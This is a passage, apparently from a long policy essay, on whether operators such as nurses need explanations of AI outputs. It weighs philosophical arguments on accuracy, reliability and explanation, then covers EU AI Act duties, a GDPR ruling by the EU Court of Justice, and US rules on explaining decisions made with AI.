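Every nurse would take the what-if test and then judge a mix of correct and incorrect scores. If the nurses in the taught-explanation group pass the test but catch no more mistakes than the taught-medicine group, understanding the model doesn't help them, or helps no more than the same hours of medical practice. If they catch more mistakes, while the ordinary-explanation group fails the test and does no better than the score-only group, then understanding the model helps, but the usual explanations don't provide it.

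The taught-medicine group is needed because any training might make nurses more or less attentive. Buijsman reports an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 for business problems it handled badly. Those given a short training in how to use it did 29% worse than consultants without AI, and those who used it without training did 16% worse. The researchers should also keep every nurse in her assigned group when they analyze the results, even if she never passes the test. If they dropped the nurses who failed, the taught-explanation group would contain only the most capable nurses.

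The choice of mistakes would matter as much as the choice of groups. Some should have a cause that the explanation can reveal, such as a model that treats asthma as protective. Others should come from false data, such as a mistyped pulse. Understanding the model would help a nurse catch the first kind, but even with perfect understanding she would have to look at the patient to catch the second.

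## Deciding whether tested accuracy can stand in for explanation

Since explanations so often fail to help operators catch mistakes, a hospital might ask only how often a system is right. Several philosophers think this would be enough. Buijsman connects their position with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial, which is just if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent, even though courts sometimes convict innocent people. A hospital could likewise justify an opaque model by how often it is right.

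### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine has always relied on things nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing for certain why it works. A doctor's judgement about how a treatment will suit an unusual patient can be just as opaque to other doctors.

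Relying on explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

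London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand causes well enough that if they can explain a bridge, they have good reason to trust it. In medicine, a careful test is often better evidence than a plausible explanation, so he thinks a general preference for explainable systems over more accurate ones will harm patients.

The comparison with drugs has a limit, though. A trial of aspirin tests the treatment that doctors will actually give. A model's accuracy on old records shows how well it predicts, but not what happens to patients when doctors act on its predictions. London would accept this limit. He wants trials that compare a model with ordinary care and measure patients' health, and he would restrict the model to the tasks it was tested on, much as doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions.

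He applies the same idea to the pneumonia network. He thinks it was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. But to test whether asthma patients with pneumonia were safe at home, someone would have had to send some of them home. Caruana's team never had to run that test, because they had read the rule about asthma. Even if trials are the best evidence about a treatment, developers have a reason to inspect a model, because people need a way to tell which trials are too dangerous to run.

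### What makes a system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. On this view, if a hospital has a reliable system for calculating chemotherapy doses, its staff can trust a dose without knowing how the system arrived at it.

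Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation raises the same problem of trust as the output it explains. If a second program produces a heat map of what the first one did, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program is opaque as well. This objection applies to many post-hoc explanations, but not to Caruana's later pneumonia model, because people can read its curves without a second program.

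"Reliable" here means more than a high score on a test. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model.
- **Track record.** They look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
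- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system makes sense in their field.

Buijsman shows why the last indicator matters with the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but it would still be unreliable in this sense because experts know that face shape is not a sign of criminality. However, experts can apply this check only if they know that the system uses faces, so they need at least a rough idea of what its outputs depend on.

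Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about how reliability relates to transparency (some insight into a system's inner workings). They offer reliability as an alternative to transparency, but they also propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient. If it is necessary, nobody can establish that a system is reliable without looking inside it, so reliability is no longer an alternative. They say the relationship between the two needs more work.

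Their conclusion is also narrower than Buijsman suggests. They say that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but that acting on it takes more, whereas he reads them as saying that a reliable system is acceptable for high-risk use. Suppose a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. The doctors agree about the risk, so a more accurate system wouldn't settle which of them is right.

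In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, and must understand the input data and its quality. This is very close to premise 2 of the operator argument, that operators must be able to tell when an output is wrong. But Durán and Jongsma reject premise 3, that operators can tell only if they understand why the system produced the output.

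### Three supposed needs for explanation

According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan considers three problems that explanations are supposed to solve and argues that each has another solution.

The justification problem is that decision-makers need a reason to believe an output. Krishnan again answers that a reliable process provides one. This works as long as the operator knows nothing special about the case. A nurse who saw a patient use an inhaler has a reason to doubt that patient's score, and she can't work out how far it is off from the model's record over thousands of patients.

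Krishnan's second problem is discrimination, which she thinks people can find by comparing outcomes across groups and correct with methods that don't require an explainable model. A case Miller describes partly supports her. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of its own decisions, then realised that the tool almost never shortlisted women, even though gender was not an input. The results alone were enough to reveal this. Amazon also found that the word "women" or "female" on a CV seemed to be enough for the tool to reject someone. An applicant who had led a women's computing club could not have learned this from the overall figures, but would have needed to know it to show that the tool had treated her unfairly.

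The reconciliation problem is how to combine a person's judgement with a machine's. Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the system used. Buijsman finds this unlikely because experiments with feature-importance scores have shown little benefit. But a list of inputs is different from a set of importance scores. If the nurse knows that the model uses a patient's pulse and has no information about medication, she can see that it couldn't have accounted for the inhaler. The hospital could print that list once and post it on the wall. She couldn't work out from the list how much to adjust the model's score, but she couldn't do that from most explanations either.

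### Whether people ask more of AI than of each other

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are much less transparent than people assume, and worry that some proposed rules would require more of AI than anyone requires of a judge or a doctor. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar suspicion from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people want more openness from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

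Zerilli and colleagues still see a role for explanation. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we explain what people do by their beliefs and aims instead of by what happens in their brains, and they think algorithmic decisions should be explained in the same way. Vaassen gives examples of such explanations in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022). A hiring committee reports that a candidate's references were unconvincing or that she lacks relevant experience, and nobody asks for the neural details. By this standard, a bank would still have to give a reason like "your debts are too high for your income", but it would not have to disclose its model's weights.

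Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken.

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. He thinks the processes nobody can see are what matter. Human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform and stable. AI systems change quickly and are trained on different data for different goals. A human recruiter will be racist in ways we can predict, but a machine might be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

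This fits the operator's situation well. A nurse knows the mistakes a tired colleague tends to make, but not the ones a new model tends to make. But Hill's argument supports extra scrutiny of AI in general, which need not include explanations. If the problem is that a model's mistakes are unfamiliar, testing it on thousands of cases might make them familiar sooner than explaining each output would. Hill also doesn't measure how uniform human errors are, so his comparison rests on examples.

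Other defenders of a double standard point to malfunctions. Buijsman mentions a Tesla that slowed down on a highway because its software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. A human kind of explanation, such as "It thought it saw a traffic light", might satisfy the driver, but the engineer who has to repair the software needs to know more. This is a reason to expect more explanation from machines than from people, but again the person who needs it is not the operator.

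A different reply is that giving reasons changes how people behave. A manager who says she promotes staff on their sales figures will often feel bound to do so next time, because others can hold her to it. Current explanation methods don't have this effect on a model. Reporting that a model relied on income in one case does nothing to make it rely on income in the next.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives three further reasons for extra scrutiny. One system can make the same kind of decision about thousands of people, a lawyer can't cross-examine it, and its scores are exact enough to test. If an applicant scored 0.73 and needed 0.80, someone could change one fact in her application and see whether she would have passed. The paper proposes giving people a right to such tests, through licensed representatives in high-risk cases, without making companies disclose how their models work. A test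 could be more useful to a rejected applicant than the company's own explanation.

### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

Buijsman's main objection is that even if only outcomes matter, as the critics hold, a system's accuracy alone does not determine them, because they also depend on the person who uses it.

A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose each case has one right answer and one wrong one. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, f the share of its right outputs that operators follow, and c the share of its wrong outputs that they correct. The share of correct final decisions is

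D = a × f + (1 − a) × c

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models. The first is 95% accurate, but nurses follow only 80% of its right scores and correct 30% of its wrong ones, so they make the right decision 77.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775). The second is 85% accurate, but nurses follow 90% of its right scores and correct half of its wrong ones, so they make the right decision 84% of the time (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84). The less accurate model leads to better decisions. These numbers are invented, but the recruiters who did worse with a more accurate AI show that this can happen.

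In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes. Miller adds that people who distrust a tool from the start will never use it long enough to learn that it is accurate, and may abandon it after a few mistakes. If so, clinicians would make little use of an opaque system, and its accuracy would do patients little good. A hospital should check this by watching what its clinicians do, since people don't always avoid the tools they say they dislike.

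Buijsman is right that accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter, but he has much weaker evidence for his next claim, that explanations would improve f and c. If he is right that the explanations in the failed experiments never produced understanding, those experiments didn't test whether understanding helps, so they can't support his claim. The successes he cites, such as the maze experiments, mostly didn't require anyone to understand the AI.

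He also argues that explaining ourselves takes effort, so we probably wouldn't do it for important decisions unless it improved them. This may be partly right, but people also explain themselves to be polite, to persuade others or to avoid blame. And a colleague who gives a reason can answer follow-up questions, unlike a list of three risk factors.

An explanation that makes nurses more suspicious will raise c in the formula but may lower f. If the system is 95% accurate, right scores outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so if nurses follow 1 percentage point fewer of the right scores, they have to correct 19 percentage points more of the wrong ones to break even. If the system is 80% accurate, they have to correct only 4 points more. (This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad.) Explanations of very accurate systems therefore have to help nurses identify the wrong outputs, because general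 suspicion will cause more errors than it prevents.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, nobody can object to it on the grounds of outcomes. If only outcomes matter, the choice depends on a trial of the whole arrangement with real operators, and the hospital should be willing to accept either result.

### Correcting mistakes after the decision

Buijsman's second argument about outcomes doesn't depend on what operators notice at the time. Organisations improve by correcting their mistakes, and he thinks they often need reasons to do that.

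A person who objects to a bank's decision may think the data were false or incomplete, in which case she needs to know which data the bank used, but not how its model works. If she accepts the facts but objects to the reasoning, she needs to know what it was. Buijsman discusses a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer that would let people suggest a different boundary between acceptance and refusal and test it against the system's own. He thinks it would be hard to apply to an opaque model, because nobody knows exactly where the model's boundary lies. Even if an alternative system would have approved her, that doesn't show that it makes better decisions.

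Developers, by contrast, need reasons so they can prevent the same mistake from happening again. They can sometimes work out the reasons from the outputs. The moon is round and yellowish, so it was not hard to guess why the Tesla's software mistook it for a traffic light. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose this way.

Knowing why a system fails doesn't always let developers fix it, either. Buijsman admits that his hope for targeted fixes may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it on different data. Some newer methods let them adjust particular parts of a network, but the changes may have unintended effects elsewhere.

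This second argument is stronger than the one about reliance, because it is hard to dispute a reason without knowing it. But it supports giving reasons to the person who complains and the developer who investigates, rather than to the operator.

### Reasons that would hold even if outcomes were equal

Two banks could approve and refuse exactly the same applicants, with one explaining its decisions and the other sending only the result. An outcome-based argument gives no reason to prefer either bank, but many people would say the second treats its applicants worse.

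Buijsman collects several accounts of what is wrong with unexplained decisions. Vredenburgh's appeals to a right to informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and they need to know afterwards what happened so they can object to mistakes and unfairness. A loan applicant with a missed payment could plan to reapply once her income rises, but only if she knows that income counts.

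Vaassen is concerned with autonomy, people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. He thinks secret criteria threaten autonomy whether a machine or a committee applies them, so his argument doesn't involve a double standard. The argument also limits how much anyone has to disclose, because the applicant needs to know what to do differently, and she couldn't learn that from a neural network's weights.

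Lazar focuses on how AI systems create and intensify some people's power over others. He argues that in a democracy, those who hold power must exercise it legitimately. He thinks good results can't make up for a lack of legitimacy, just as wisdom wouldn't make a dictator's rule legitimate.

All three are mainly about the person a decision affects. They support the conclusion that the bank owes its applicants reasons, not that its loan officers must understand the model. The bank could meet either obligation without meeting the other. A loan officer who understands every score but never tells applicants anything satisfies the operator argument but leaves the applicants no better off. The bank could also send each applicant an accurate letter generated by its software, even if the loan officer couldn't explain any of it.

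Chan argues that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A doctor can hardly do this without understanding something herself. Durán and Jongsma reply that she has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. They consider a system that ranks treatments by how long patients will live. A patient who cares more about avoiding suffering might want a different treatment from the one ranked first. If the system shows only its first choice, the patient loses a say because the other options are missing. A completely transparent system that showed only one option would have the same fault, and an opaque one could avoid it by listing several treatments with their risks and side effects.

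This reply is convincing about the choice between treatments, because a doctor can describe the treatments from her own knowledge. It is less convincing when the patient asks the reason for the diagnosis and the doctor can only say that the model found the disease.

Some of these demands don't require explanations of individual outputs. Buijsman describes frameworks in which an organisation publishes what its system is for, what it optimises, how accurate and biased it is, and how well human oversight works. With this information, people could protest against the use of the system as a whole, but they couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake about them.

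### What could replace an explanation

Operators who don't get explanations still need protection against bad outputs. The most obvious protection is to test the system on local cases before anyone relies on it. Local tests can reveal differences in reliability between sites. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

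Overall accuracy can also hide poor results for some groups. Suppose a model is right about 846 of a hospital's 900 typical patients (94%) and 54 of its 100 patients from nursing homes. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but for the nursing-home patients it does little better than a coin toss. The hospital will notice only if it measures their accuracy separately. Small tests are also weak evidence about rare mistakes. If staff check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, regards opacity as a problem partly because it can make ensuring that a model will work on new patients harder. Someone who knows what a model relies on has a better idea of which groups to test.

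Monitoring continues the test after the hospital starts using the system. It can detect that accuracy has dropped since a software update, for example, but only after some patients have received wrong scores. It also requires knowing what the right answer was, and acting on the system's output can make that impossible. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. If doctors treat a high-risk patient aggressively and she survives, her score may look like a false alarm even though it led to the treatment that saved her.

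Another substitute is a statement of uncertainty with every output. Unlike an average, it can vary between patients, so it can point the nurse to the doubtful cases. Durán and Jongsma accept it as one indicator of reliability but agree with Grote that it is not enough by itself. A stated probability can match the hospital's records and still mislead, as a low predicted risk for asthma patients would have done in the pneumonia case. The system also usually cannot detect that its data are wrong, so if an inhaler has raised a patient's pulse, it may give a wrong output and state little uncertainty.

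Buijsman would change the job instead of the information. He thinks the trouble starts when a system's output has nearly the same content as the final decision, so that the human can only agree or disagree. He wants to give AI roles in which people can explain their decisions without having to explain the AI, and he offers three examples:

- **Sepsis.** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. It doesn't say whether the patient has sepsis. The clinician decides on the basis of test results she understands.
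- **Breast screening.** In a Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either found something suspicious, the woman went for further tests. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and detected more cancers.
- **Insurance claims.** A system approves claims with high scores automatically. Employees examine the rest without the AI's help, so a person can explain every refusal.

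These designs deal with much of the operator's problem, because nobody has to judge whether an opaque output is right. They also show that objecting to all automatic decisions is too simple. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, there is a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The insurer's system does act autonomously, but it can only approve claims. Customers have no reason to contest an approval, and the company can find wrongly paid claims by checking a sample.

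In each design, the system still affects people in ways that nobody may be able to explain. If it gives claims from one group high scores less often, those customers will wait longer and face more questions, even if the employees eventually pay them. In the screening study, the AI replaced a second radiologist, so if the first radiologist misses a woman's cancer, she depends on the AI to find it. If the AI also misses it, nobody can tell her why.

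The clinician makes the diagnosis, but the sepsis system influences which evidence she sees. She can explain her conclusion by citing the tests she ordered. If the system never suggested the test that would have revealed the infection, her explanation may sound complete even though the diagnosis is wrong. Buijsman's proposal assumes that clinicians will remain good at choosing tests themselves, so a hospital that adopts it should regularly have them choose tests before they see the system's suggestions.

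## What laws and regulators require to be explained

The law does not always allow designs like the insurer's, in which nobody has to explain an individual AI output. The European Union and the United States both require explanations of some decisions made with AI, but their rules differ on who must understand what, how well, and for what purpose.

### What the AI Act requires for operators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

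Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is normally an organisation, such as a hospital. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. This information could help a nurse who saw a patient use an inhaler judge whether the system had taken that into account.

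The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This suggests that a system can comply without that ability.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, is about the people who oversee the system, such as the hospital's nurses. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

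- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such outputs
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

The purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article specifies both an audience and a purpose, unlike any of the six research definitions compared earlier.

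But neither article defines "interpret". It could mean what Speith and colleagues call recognising a score, or it could mean assessing the score, which is much more demanding. A vendor could claim that recognising the score is enough, although that won't help a nurse decide when to override it.

The articles also don't require her to know why the model produced the score. They come close to stating premise 2 of the operator argument, that operators must be able to tell when an output is wrong, but they don't commit the EU to premise 3, that operators can tell only if they understand the reasons for the output. A provider could try to comply by supplying clear instructions, warnings about unusual patients and good training material, while leaving the model opaque.

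For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two people can compare a face with a photograph without knowing how the software matched them, just as the bank can check a suspicious payment by calling the customer.

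### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems. The preamble gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

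A standard could settle what it means to interpret an output correctly. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal for this purpose, regulators presume that the company meets the matching requirements of the Act. The most relevant candidate is a European draft called prEN 18229-3. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), describes it as terminology, requirements and guidance for transparency and human oversight, and does not mark it as harmonised. The German institute's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, so the text could still change.

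The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include both provisions on operators. Until a standard or guidelines define "interpret", a hospital that buys software should write its own definition into the contract.

Even after the new dates, these duties may never apply to many systems. Under Article 111, as amended by the Parliament and Council, the Act generally covers high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic could buy a triage tool in November 2027, never significantly change it, and never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

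### The right to an explanation in Article 86

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, lets people subject to a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

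The explanation here must cover the decision and not just the output. The loan applicant who scored 3 could expect the bank to tell her that it used a score, that it required a 4 and that a loan officer declined to make an exception. It is less clear whether "the main elements" include the reasons she scored 3. A bank could argue that the score is one element of the decision but that the reasons for the score are not.

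The article doesn't state a purpose that would settle this. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. On that reading, the applicant would need the reasons for her score, because she couldn't effectively challenge it without them.

Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes those used in critical infrastructure. A patient could ask for an explanation if an emergency department uses AI to decide which patients to see first. She has no right to one under this article if the system is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even though a wrong diagnosis might harm her more than a long wait.

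The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, going by the wording, it has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention Article 86.

The right in Article 86 may apply to almost no systems yet. Article 111's exemption for older systems covers the Act in general, and every system in use in October 2026 was on the market before the December 2027 cutoff. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it until that date, and afterwards only over a new or significantly changed system. A court might read the two provisions differently, but applicants should not count on Article 86 for now. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an older law often does for fully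 automated decisions.

### A refused phone contract

The older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

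In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score. The score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the agency gave her nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a second court, in Vienna, had to work out what the agency actually owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed four items:

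- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

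The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the information had to contain, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Its main purpose is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a company must give one even if its system is complex.

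Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets the GDPR's requirement. A vendor who handed over a file of weights would not meet it either, though they would have explained the output under Erasmus and colleagues' account of explanation.

The CJEU also told the Vienna court that it might be enough to explain how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank in the earlier example could tell its applicant that it would have approved her with $5,000 more income. It could find this out by rerunning the model with a higher income, even if the model is opaque.

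This approach fits the purpose the CJEU had in mind. Suppose CK learned that she would have passed with a different address. Moving house to get a phone would be impractical, but she could object that her address is a bad reason to refuse her. Buchholz recommends counterfactuals for this use.

But the ruling doesn't specify which changes a company has to report. If either a higher income or a different address would have reversed the refusal, the company might mention only the income. Its statement would be accurate, but CK would never learn about the address, which she had more reason to dispute. To prevent this, a regulator or court would have to require companies to report every factor that could have changed the result on its own, or at least the most contestable ones.

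### Who checks whether the explanation is true

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, and CK's case shows why it is needed. The CJEU said that if the agency used a different profile from the one it described to her, it must explain how it arrived at the one it actually used. A plausible account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough.

The ruling doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model. Courts will have to decide in later cases whether an approximation such as LIME's counts as describing the principles actually applied.

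CK can't easily check the explanation herself. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could simply give false information. The CJEU did not give individuals a general power to verify what they are told, and it did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores. Instead, a company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or third parties' data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

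This arrangement lets someone with more power than CK look at the evidence, but only if there is a dispute. A customer who receives a false but convincing explanation may never complain, and then no authority or court will look at the evidence.

The ruling is less clear about how detailed the explanation must be. According to the judgment, CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the case, adds "and how they have been used". Telling her "we used your age and address" would satisfy the judgment's wording but not the press release's. The press release isn't binding, but the judgment's reference to procedure and principles supports the fuller reading.

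In CK's case, the agency calculated the score but the phone company refused the contract. An earlier CJEU ruling prevents companies from avoiding the GDPR by splitting the work this way. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of that ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer someone a contract. A bank whose loan officers nearly always follow the score may therefore owe applicants an explanation, even though a person signs every refusal.

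The GDPR may change. A second set of amendments that would revise it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), an overview by a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

### Explanations in American law

*Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, reviews when American society and law expect people to explain their decisions. Both typically expect an explanation when the decision affected someone else, there is some benefit in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect that it was. The explanation has to show whether and how particular factors influenced the outcome. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought AI systems could usually provide this and recommended holding them, for now, to a standard similar to the one for humans.

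The law sometimes does not require an explanation. If a badly designed product injures someone, the manufacturer can be liable regardless of how it arrived at the design. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that this puts the burden of testing on the company, which has the expertise to do it. In employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one sex can be enough to require the employer to give an explanation. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to demand one without first knowing what went wrong in her case.

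In credit, the duty to explain doesn't depend on suspicion. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B has long allowed lenders to choose those reasons from a score in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the earlier loan example, the main reason was the missed payment under the first comparison and income under the second. The bank could send either of two truthful letters with different principal reasons. Neither letter would have to mention that an extra $5,000 of income would have been enough.

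The US rule closest to the operator argument concerns clinical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

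Here explainability is optional, but it gives vendors a way to avoid regulation. A vendor can still sell an opaque model, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device and may require evidence that it is safe and effective. The law treats an explanation that a doctor can review as a partial substitute for official scrutiny. An X-ray system can't get this exemption, however good its heat map is, because it analyses images.

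The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption recommended that vendors describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so these recommendations may have changed.

The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is bad. The apartment-price experiments give a reason to doubt this, because seeing the formula made people worse at correcting an obvious mistake. If doctors behave similarly, exempt software could reach patients without an official safety review or an effective check by the doctor. An opaque system that has gone through a clinical trial might be safer.

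### What each rule specifies

| Rule | Audience | Object | Standard | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | The output, with the system's capabilities and limits | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Appropriate use and legal compliance |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The output, with the system's capacities and limits | Able to interpret the output "correctly", which the article leaves undefined | Less risk to health, safety and fundamental rights |
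| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | Open |
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Concise and intelligible | Expressing a view and contesting the decision |
| US exemption for clinical software | The health professional | The basis for a recommendation | Able to review it independently | Preventing primary reliance on the software |
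| US credit-denial notices | The applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal | Specific | Open in the notice rule itself |

These rules regulate what a company provides, or what a reader should be able to do with it, but none of them requires proof that the reader understood. A bank doesn't have to test whether applicants can use its letters, and a vendor doesn't have to show that nurses interpret its scores correctly.

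This gap is tolerable for decision subjects. A bank can't test whether everyone it refuses understands its letter, though it could try the letter on a sample of customers first, and an applicant who finds it confusing can ask again or complain. The gap is more serious for operators, because a nurse who misreads a score may not realise it, and the patient bears the consequences.

The EU has recently moved further from requiring results. The Parliament and Council describe the Act's original rule on AI literacy as an obligation to ensure that staff were AI literate. The amended rule requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, so they could comply by offering a course even if nobody learned from it.

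The best textual basis for a stricter approach is Article 14(1), which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. If a trial showed that trained nurses missed most of a system's wrong scores, a regulator could reasonably argue that the nurses cannot oversee it effectively, however clear its explanations are. But Article 14(1) doesn't require anyone to run such a trial.

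## Writing a requirement that can be tested: a worked example

A hospital can write such a trial into its contract with the vendor without waiting for a regulator to demand one. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads ward patients' vital signs and lab results and alerts the nurse when it predicts that a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The nurse then decides whether to call the emergency team. Many alerts will be false, and every needless call takes the team away from other patients. The draft contract's only sentence on explainability is "The system shall be explainable to its users."

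The hospital should replace this sentence before it chooses a product. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, the guideline recommends discussing explainability requirements before developing the model, though it doesn't require every system to be explainable. After development, it may be too late to choose an interpretable model.

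### What the 2026 definitions add

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions of an explanation and combined them. On their account, an explanation is information that contributes to a representative of a target group understanding an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. The representative is a typical member of the group, with the background knowledge to be expected of one. For the alert, this gives:

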